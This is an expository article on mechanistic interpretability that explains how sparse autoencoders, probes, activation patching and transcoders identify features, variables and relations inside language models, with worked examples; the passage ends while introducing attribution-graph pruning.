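# Identifiable Components for Variables and Relations in Neural Networks

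## Activations, features, variables and relations

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. A language model has billions of weights, set by training, and computes many intermediate values for every text, but none of these numbers come with labels. Researchers must first divide them into components, meaning any parts they can study separately. Most of the components catalogued so far describe a single word in its context, for example that it names a city or expresses praise. A network that follows a story or carries out a calculation also needs other kinds of components, such as a quantity whose value can change or a record of which item goes with which.

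### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Alice lives in Paris." might become five tokens, four words and a full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and from then on keeps one vector for each token position. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then works on these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most later work uses. At each position runs a *residual stream*, a vector to which every layer adds its result:

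$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the contributions of the layer's two halves. Below, an *activation* is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position, usually $h_\ell$. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative.

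The attention half moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. The larger the inner product of a position's key with the query, the more weight that position receives. The head then takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The vector at "Paris" can thus contain information about "Alice", three tokens back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token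 in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

There is no reason to expect each of the $d$ numbers in the residual stream to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary. The neurons inside an MLP layer are better candidates, because the non-linear function is applied to each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. But single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

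### Activations as sums of concept vectors

If neither the entries of the stream nor the neurons are the natural parts, directions in the space may be. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one concept, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that concept in the text $x$, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. For example, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) suggests that the vector for "Paris" might be a sum of vectors for France, capital cities and art, with nothing for baseball. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with numbers, in which the vectors for "dogs", [2.0, −0.3], and "jump", [0.6, 1.8], add to give the vector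 for "dogs jump", [2.6, 1.5].

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover everything in a network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker version, that some concepts have a direction of their own, has a great deal of evidence behind it but is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, layer, concept and test data.

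A companion idea concerns numbers. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. The *superposition hypothesis* says that models store them anyway, $m$ much larger than $d$, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The cost is interference. With vectors of length one, an analyst who measures concept $i$ by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation gets

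$$\langle v_i, h \rangle = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

The first term is the right answer and the rest is noise from other concepts. If at most $k$ concepts are active at once, with strengths no greater than one, and any two directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, the noise stays below $\varepsilon$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that this simple linear readout doesn't work with far fewer. Because the bound depends only on the logarithm of $m$, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together.

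That shows that superposition is possible, but it is less certain whether large language models rely on it. If they do, we would expect to see neurons with several meanings. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and some researchers think superposition is the wrong explanation altogether.

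The word *feature* has no agreed meaning in this literature. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) mentions definitions ranging from any function of the input to anything that might get its own neuron in an infinitely large network. Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that a dictionary method has learned, with a strength at each token. The best-known dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a long list. The features a method learns may not match the concept vectors that, under the hypothesis, exist inside the model.

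### Who lives where

The texts "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." contain the same words but pair the people with different cities.

A feature for Paris would be strong at the token "Paris" in both texts and close to zero at "lives". It describes one token in its context, and it would look much the same in a travel guide. Alice's city, by contrast, is a *variable*, a quantity in the network's computation that takes one of several values and that an analyst can change with predictable effects. Its value is Paris in the first text and London in the twin. If the network has such a variable, setting it to Rome should make the model continue "Alice takes the metro in" with "Rome" and should leave Bob's city unchanged. A feature could carry a variable, but the way dictionary methods learn their directions doesn't guarantee it.

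A *state* is a variable whose value persists over many tokens and which the network updates as the text goes on. Alice's city is an example. If the text describes the weather for a page and then reports that Alice has moved to Madrid, a reader remembers her old city throughout that page and updates it on learning of the move.

A *relation* is a fact about how two or more items are connected that can't be determined from a list of the items alone. For example, "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London" and "Alice lives in London and Bob lives in Paris" contain the same people and cities but state different relations between them. *Binding* is whatever the network does to mark that a given attribute, here a city, belongs to a given entity.

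The weighted sum runs into trouble at exactly this point. Take a position that has to summarise both sentences, say the last full stop, and suppose that the activation there is the plain sum of the vectors for the four items. For the first text and for its twin it is

$$h_1 = v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{London}}$$

$$h_2 = v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{London}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{Paris}}$$

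Addition ignores order, so $h_1 = h_2$. If the rest of the model received only this vector, any later computation would give the same result for both texts, so the model would have to name the same city for Alice. Weighting the vectors does not help if the weights measure only how strongly each item is present. Weights that varied with, say, the order of mention could help, but their pattern would then be a binding code, which a catalogue of the four items would not include.

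The difficulty is much older than language models. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The paper's own example is a network with units for colours and units for shapes, which responds to a red apple and a green pear just as it does to a green apple and a red pear. This is called the "superposition catastrophe". It is different from the superposition hypothesis above, because it would occur even if every concept had its own dimension.

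One solution is to keep the formula but use a single vector for each pair, such as Alice-in-Paris or Bob-in-London, so that the two sums differ. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely, because the model would have to learn a separate vector for every combination. A thousand names and a thousand cities would require a million pair vectors instead of two thousand vectors for the individual names and cities. By the bound of Garg and colleagues, this increase would less than double the number of dimensions needed, if the number of concepts active at once stays the same. Learning the vectors is harder, since a pair that never occurred in training would have no vector. The model could not represent the first Alice to live in some small town, for example.

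The argument is also limited to one vector at one position, whereas a transformer keeps the vectors at all positions. An attention head may add information about Alice to the vector at "Paris", and a head at the end of the text may retrieve it when the model has to answer a question about Alice. Current language models answer such questions easily, so the relation must be somewhere in the activations, either as something extra in the sum or spread over several positions.

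### Reading information out and changing it

To find out where it is, analysts rely on two basic tests. A *linear probe* checks whether one can read a piece of information out of an activation. The analyst collects activations from many texts, in this case at the last full stop of a few thousand stories about people and cities, labels each with the right answer (Alice's city), and fits a simple classifier of the form

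$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from the fitting and $g$ turns the scores into a prediction. Then she measures its accuracy on stories that she kept aside. If the full stop held nothing but the plain sum, a probe for "does the text mention Paris?" could be perfect, while a probe for Alice's city could do no better than a coin toss on pairs of twins.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer from scattered information, and its success would then reflect its own abilities. A common safeguard, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and measure how much of the accuracy remains.

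A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the variable is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other.

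The second test, *activation patching*, checks whether the network uses what is there. It is an intervention: the analyst changes an activation while the model runs and watches the output. She runs the model on the twin text and saves the activation at some layer and position. Then she runs it on the original, followed by a prompt such as "Alice's home city is", puts the saved activation in place of the model's own, and lets the remaining layers proceed as usual. The effect is

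$$s = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[h \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ the saved activation, and $M$ a measure of the output, for example the score of "Paris" minus the score of "London". If the answer flips to London, the position and layer that she patched carry information on which the answer depends. She can also swap only the part of the vector that lies along one direction, which tests that direction and leaves the rest alone.

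A variable can pass the first test and fail the second. The probe may read Alice's city from the full stop with near-perfect accuracy while the attention heads that produce the answer take it directly from the token "Paris". Patching the full stop then doesn't change the answer. Such unused information is expected in a residual stream, where information stays until some layer removes it. Alternatively, the probe may have learned a different variable that matches Alice's city in the training data. If Alice comes first in every story, a probe for "the city mentioned first" scores just as well as one for Alice's city, so fitting the probe can't determine which of the two it has learned.

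Wattenberg and Viégas construct a third, hypothetical case, in which a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A concept such as toxicity then has two directions, the original one for the current word and a transformed one for the word before. A probe fitted at the ends of prompts, where the last word is harmless, might find only the transformed direction, while the next word the model writes might depend mostly on the original. If so, subtracting the direction the probe found would do little to make the model less toxic. They also cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for changing it.

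Patching also has limits. When a patch has no effect, the network may still use the information, because another copy elsewhere can produce the same answer. When swapping the whole vector has an effect, the test shows that the location matters but not which part of the vector was responsible, because the swap transfers everything that distinguishes the two texts at that point.

A direction that passes both tests may still be one of many that would. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but other structures may do the same, and the direction may not fully explain how the model refuses. The weighted-sum formula also allows many answers, because one can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways. One analyst may report a vector for Alice and a vector for Paris, while another reports a single vector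 for the pair, and both may rebuild the activation equally well. Some disagreements are harmless, such as a different order in the list or a flipped sign. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) even calls the hypothesis a family of claims, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Other disagreements, like the one over Alice and Paris, are about what the parts of the network are. Components are identifiable, roughly, when only harmless disagreements are possible. We can therefore ask of every method which components a second analyst would find again if she started afresh on the same network.

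## How sparse autoencoders extract features from single tokens

Most of the features in today's catalogues come from sparse autoencoders, which address an older problem called sparse dictionary learning. The goal is to find a list of directions such that each vector in a large collection is roughly a weighted sum of only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on this problem in the 1990s with images of natural scenes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse dictionary learning to the activations of language models. If a model stores its concepts in superposition, with few active at once, the directions that give the sparsest sums may be the concept vectors.

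### From an activation to a sparse code

The analyst first runs the language model on a large body of text and saves the activation at one layer for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used a billion tokens of web text. The autoencoder then takes one activation $h$ at a time and processes it in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

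The first step, the encoder, turns the $d$ numbers of the activation into $n$ feature strengths, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero, and the resulting list $z$ is the sparse code. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each strength $z_i$ by the direction of its feature, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. These columns are the atoms of the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both $b$ vectors to minimise a loss of the form

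$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Neither term refers to meaning or to what the language model does with the activation afterwards.

A dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Let the atoms be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length one, and let the activation be $(1.2, 1.6)$. The codes $2 d_3$, $1.2\, d_1 + 1.6\, d_2$ and $0.6\, d_1 + 0.8\, d_2 + d_3$ all reconstruct it perfectly, so the first term of the loss is the same for each. The L1 penalty, the usual one in early work, is the sum of the strengths. It is 2.0 for the single atom, 2.8 for the pair and 2.4 for the mixture of all three, so the single atom has the lowest loss.

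Whether an autoencoder should learn an atom for a combination depends on what the model computes with. Suppose that $d_1$ stands for "red" and $d_2$ for "triangle", and that the model treats colour and shape as independent. An extra atom for "red triangle" still makes the code sparser whenever the two occur together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) uses this example to explain why autoencoders merge concepts that the model may keep separate. Similarly, if Alice and Paris occurred together often enough, an autoencoder could learn an atom for Alice-in-Paris from a model that has no such unit.

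The L1 penalty also has two drawbacks. The first is that lengthening the atoms can bring the penalty close to zero without making the code any sparser. An atom of $(1.2, 1.6)$ would need a strength of only 1, and a longer one even less. Analysts prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at one. The second drawback, called shrinkage, is harder to avoid. With only $d_3$ active at strength $z$, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.4$ the strength is 1.8 instead of 2, and the reconstruction is a tenth too short. Shrinkage is one reason why researchers looked for other ways to keep codes sparse.

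### Rules for keeping only a few features

In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Any further sparsity has to come from the L1 penalty. The analyst can't set the number of active features directly, so they have to try several values of $\lambda$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) removed the penalty. Its TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error plus a small term for features that have fallen out of use. This ends the shrinkage, but every token now gets $k$ features regardless of how much there is to describe.

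BatchTopK relaxes that by keeping the $Bk$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer. On the small language model GPT-2, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and tokens with more than 80. After training, they replace the rule with one fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

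JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start, a separate one $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Here $x_i$ is the score that the encoder computes before applying $\sigma$, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The penalty for an active feature is the same whether it is weak or strong, so the penalty doesn't push down the strengths of active features. The thresholds are hard to train because a slight change to one usually leaves the code for a given activation unchanged, so the loss on that activation doesn't show which way to move the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using the scores that fall close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss over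 many activations responds when the threshold changes.

The following table applies these rules to invented scores of four features on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A: 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0.2 | Token B: 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keeps all four | keeps 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | the L1 penalty during training |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | keeps 5.0, 3.0 | keeps 1.0, 0.3 | a fixed number per token |
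| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | keeps 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 | keeps 1.0 | a fixed average per batch |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | keeps 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 | keeps 1.0 | learned thresholds and a cost per active feature |

Matryoshka autoencoders can use any of these rules, but they change the reconstruction term. The analyst picks several sizes, for example the first 1,000 features, the first 10,000 and the whole list, and training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at all of these sizes. The early features must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, which favours general features. This reduces absorption, in which a general feature stops being active on cases that have their own specific feature. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000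 features, the feature for female words was no longer active on "Lily", which had a separate feature. Matryoshka autoencoders have fewer such gaps, but their reconstruction is slightly worse.

### The first dictionaries and their labels

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder split the layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which they presented as better units of analysis than the neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Shu and colleagues mention a feature found there for sycophantic praise, which is strongly active on phrases such as "a generous and gracious man".

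Large dictionaries can contain many dead features, which never activate. In one of Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries, only 12 million of the 34 million features were ever active. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reduced the share of dead features to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4, partly by training the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. To measure how much the dictionary left out, they ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A lower reconstruction error would not have proved that the features were better. As they point out, an autoencoder with unlimited atoms could reconstruct everything by using one atom per activation, but we would learn nothing from its dictionary.

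The directions in a trained dictionary are numbered but have no names. To name a feature, an analyst collects the passages in which it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. For thousands of features, the analyst uses language models instead. One model reads the top passages and writes a description, and another tries to predict from the description alone where the feature will be active in new text. Researchers first proposed this procedure for neurons, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025).

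The prediction can be a simple matter of detection. In the version that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use, a judge model receives a description and eight passages, half of which activate the feature, and decides which ones fit. If it accepts a fraction $r^+$ of the active passages and rejects a fraction $r^-$ of the inactive ones, the score is

$$I = \frac{2\, r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

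A description that fits every passage has $r^- = 0$ and scores zero, but one that is only somewhat too broad may still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In early work, the description "the word *stop*" scored highly for this feature. Detection would show that the description is too broad only if an inactive passage contained "stop" in some other phrase, and four random passages rarely will.

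### Newer tests of what a label means

A label that fits all the passages where a feature is active may also fit many where it is inactive. Tian and colleagues use *sensitivity* to mean how reliably a feature activates on passages similar to those already known to activate it. To measure it, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor new passages do not explain these results. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, found 79 per cent of the new passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, and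 they gave the same verdict on 83 per cent of actual examples.

The low figure of six per cent comes from a test that covered only the easier part of the dictionary. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that were rarely active and those that often became inactive when the passage was cut to about ten tokens on either side. The second filter probably removed features that depend on a longer stretch of text, which are the ones we most want to know about here. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

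Labels based on top passages describe when a feature becomes active but reveal little about its effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study those effects using the model's weights. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the decoder vector by the matrix that converts the stream into token scores shows which next tokens the feature promotes. One feature in the larger Gemma 2 model promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic, in a narrow sense, if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's embedding, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in a Gemma 2 layer meet these criteria. The share depends on cutoffs set at the median of one reference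 layer, but interventions supported the distinction. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did, in at least 88 per cent of pairs at every layer tested. The remaining features may have other effects that no list of tokens would reveal, such as changing which positions a later attention head attends to.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect each time by removing it in up to 64 contexts and comparing how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Some features were value-like, chosen because swapping them changes the country that the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, in three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 25 changed the output in a consistent direction. Others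 were pointer-like, active throughout tasks in which the model has to copy a word or apply a rule given in the prompt. Their effects were even less consistent, but the model depended on them. In a task that pairs arbitrary trigger words with arbitrary labels, removing nine pointer-like features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. A feature the model depends on for copying can have such varied effects because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Neither the passages that activate such a feature most strongly nor the tokens it promotes make a good label for it.

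### Why the features describe single tokens

The loss that produces all these dictionaries is an average over positions. For $T$ tokens, with the L1 penalty, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_{t,i} \Big)$$

Nothing in this sum connects one position with the next, so analysts can shuffle the saved activations without changing which dictionary is best, and in practice they do. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes BatchTopK training as assuming that the sparse codes of different tokens are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption is plainly false for text. If Alice lives in Paris at one token, she almost certainly still lives there at the next.

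Features can still represent wider context, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. But such a feature must contribute enough at each token separately to be included in the code there. Suppose the atoms are at right angles to each other, so that the shrinkage calculation applies to each one independently. An atom that contributes an amount $a$ to the activation then gets the strength $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, anything below 0.2 disappears. Now suppose a feature for the word "Paris" contributes 2.0 at one token, and the model keeps a record of Alice's city that contributes 0.15 at each of the next 200 tokens. Leaving out the word adds $2.0^2 = 4.0$ to the total squared error, while leaving out the record adds $200 \times 0.15^2 = 4.5$. The record accounts for more of the activations in total, but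 the code omits it everywhere. If its contribution varied around 0.2, the feature would switch on and off through the passage for no visible reason. TopK has much the same effect, since the record would have to rank among the $k$ largest strengths at each token. An autoencoder that could look back at earlier tokens might record the city once and carry it forward.

Much of an activation concerns the current token, so features that describe wider context face strong competition at each position. *Tokenized SAEs* compared activations in ordinary text with those the model produces when it receives the last token alone, and found them strongly similar even in deep layers. Common words and short phrases also recur in the training data far more often than any particular wider context, so a dictionary gains a lot by reconstructing them well. *Tokenized SAEs* tested this explanation by adding a lookup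 table with one learned vector per token, which took over the token's share of the reconstruction. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, the average complexity of TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The sample is small, but the rise is what one would expect if surface detail had been using up the limited number of active features. Wang and colleagues took a larger sample, drawing 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK dictionary for a model with nine billion parameters. Only 17.2 per cent stood for a stable concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain.

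Models that reason step by step often write "wait" when they abandon one approach and try another, so a feature that is active on that word looks like a feature for backtracking. Wang and colleagues show one that is active on "wait" both when the text backtracks and when it doesn't, as in a request to wait by the entrance. A text can also backtrack without the word, for example by reporting that a route is blocked and suggesting another.

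Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, offer a mathematical reason why the word might win. They write an activation from a reasoning text as

$$h = a\, v_1 + b\, g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector, of average squared length one, spread evenly over $r$ other directions. It stands for the many ways to word and organise the same reasoning. They then prove that an L1 code retains, on average, a squared length of at most

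$$b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{r}}{2b}$$

from the second part. Take $a = b = 1$, $r = 400$ and $\lambda = 0.4$ as before. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Each of the other directions typically contributes 0.05, far below the cutoff of 0.2, and less than a ten-thousandth of their combined squared length survives, although the dictionary contains every one of them. The proof assumes that the reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If backtracking did have one, with a large enough contribution, the code would keep it as readily as the cue. So the theorem describes a way for meaning to get lost, and only experiments can tell whether this happens.

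Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features in each dictionary that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this alone activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. Those figures include quite small effects. For the Gemma 3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model, the effect was large for between 23 and 66 per cent of features. For 248 of the features that had passed this test, a language model then tried to write ordinary text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. By the researchers' criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is severe, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many useful detectors would fail it.

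A less adversarial comparison gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues searched their dictionaries for the feature that best detected backtracking, then tested that same feature on passages rewritten without verbal cues. The feature from the token-level BatchTopK dictionary detected fewer than 5 per cent of them, while one from an autoencoder trained on averages over longer passages detected 66 per cent. Both dictionaries had the same size and came from the same layer of the same model, so the activations contained a usable signal of backtracking. That signal may also be present in the token-level dictionary, spread over many features, a possibility that Ma and colleagues leave open. An analyst would have to study how features work together to find it there.

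## How attribution traces one feature to another

Analysts study how features work together using *attribution*, an estimate of how much one component contributed to another component, or to the output, on a given input. The term covers three quantities that can differ widely. A *direct contribution* is the amount that a source adds to a target's score without passing through any other feature. A *total effect* also includes every indirect route. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, define it as the change in the model's performance if the feature were set to zero. An *effect under intervention* is the result of running the model with the feature set to some other value the analyst chooses. This effect depends on that value and on what the analyst holds fixed.

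### Replacing the MLP layers

One feature's direct contribution to another would be easy to calculate if only addition lay between them, but there is usually an MLP layer in between. A sparse autoencoder feature before that layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each with a non-linear function, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An analyst may find that it activates a later feature on one text, but can't tell from this whether it always does, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

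They avoid the problem with a *transcoder*. It has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the MLP layer instead of rebuilding an activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the input vector to the MLP layer, $z$ the list of feature strengths and $\text{TC}(x)$ the transcoder's output. The transcoder's features replace the neurons, and only a few are active at a time. A feature in a later transcoder takes input from the stream through its own encoder vector, so its link to an earlier feature is the inner product of two fixed vectors. Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from a sparse autoencoder.

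Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use *cross-layer transcoders*. Each feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it helps to imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the cross-layer transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chains an analyst has to follow, because models often repeat a signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. With the separate transcoders,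 Copenhagen and Denmark features also appeared to reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph does not show it.

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, matching only half the time makes the replacement a poor substitute for the original, and its errors build up from layer to layer.

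To study a single prompt, they therefore build a *local replacement model*. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and hold the attention weights and normalisation (the step that rescales the stream before it enters a layer) at the values observed in the original model. The outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach their answer in the same way.

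### Computing one edge

Everything between two features in the local replacement model is linear. Normalisation only multiplies a vector by a constant, because the number it divides by, which usually depends on the vector, is fixed. The weights that an attention head usually computes for each position are also fixed, so the head multiplies the vector at an earlier position by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position.

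Let a source feature $s$ have strength $a_s$ and output direction $d_s$, and let the target $t$ have input direction $e_t$. The source adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. A matrix $M$ collects all the linear routes from there to the place where the target reads, including those through attention heads. The target takes the inner product of its input direction with what arrives, so the source contributes

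$$A_{s \to t} = e_t^\top M\, (a_s d_s) = a_s\, (e_t^\top M d_s) = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each edge of the graph is the source feature's strength multiplied by a linear weight. A cross-layer feature has several output directions, so its edge is the sum of their contributions. The target feature's score, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges and its bias.

Suppose that feature 1 has strength 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, while feature 2 has strength 3.0 and a weight of −0.2. The transcoder's error contributes another 0.3, and the bias is 0.1. The score is

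$$2.0 \times 0.5 + 3.0 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$$

The direct contribution of feature 1 is 1.0, which is more than the target's entire score. If feature 1 also supplies 2.0 of feature 2's 3.0, and all thresholds are zero, then removing feature 1 would lower feature 2 to 1.0 and the target to $-0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The total effect of feature 1 is only 0.6. Setting feature 1 to −2.0 instead switches feature 2 off and lowers the target's score to $-1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = -0.6$, so the target switches off too. Its strength falls by 0.8, whereas doubling the total effect would predict a fall of 1.2.

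### From a raw graph to a readable one

An *attribution graph* has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each position, and each likely next token. It also has *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the analyst has to prune the graph.

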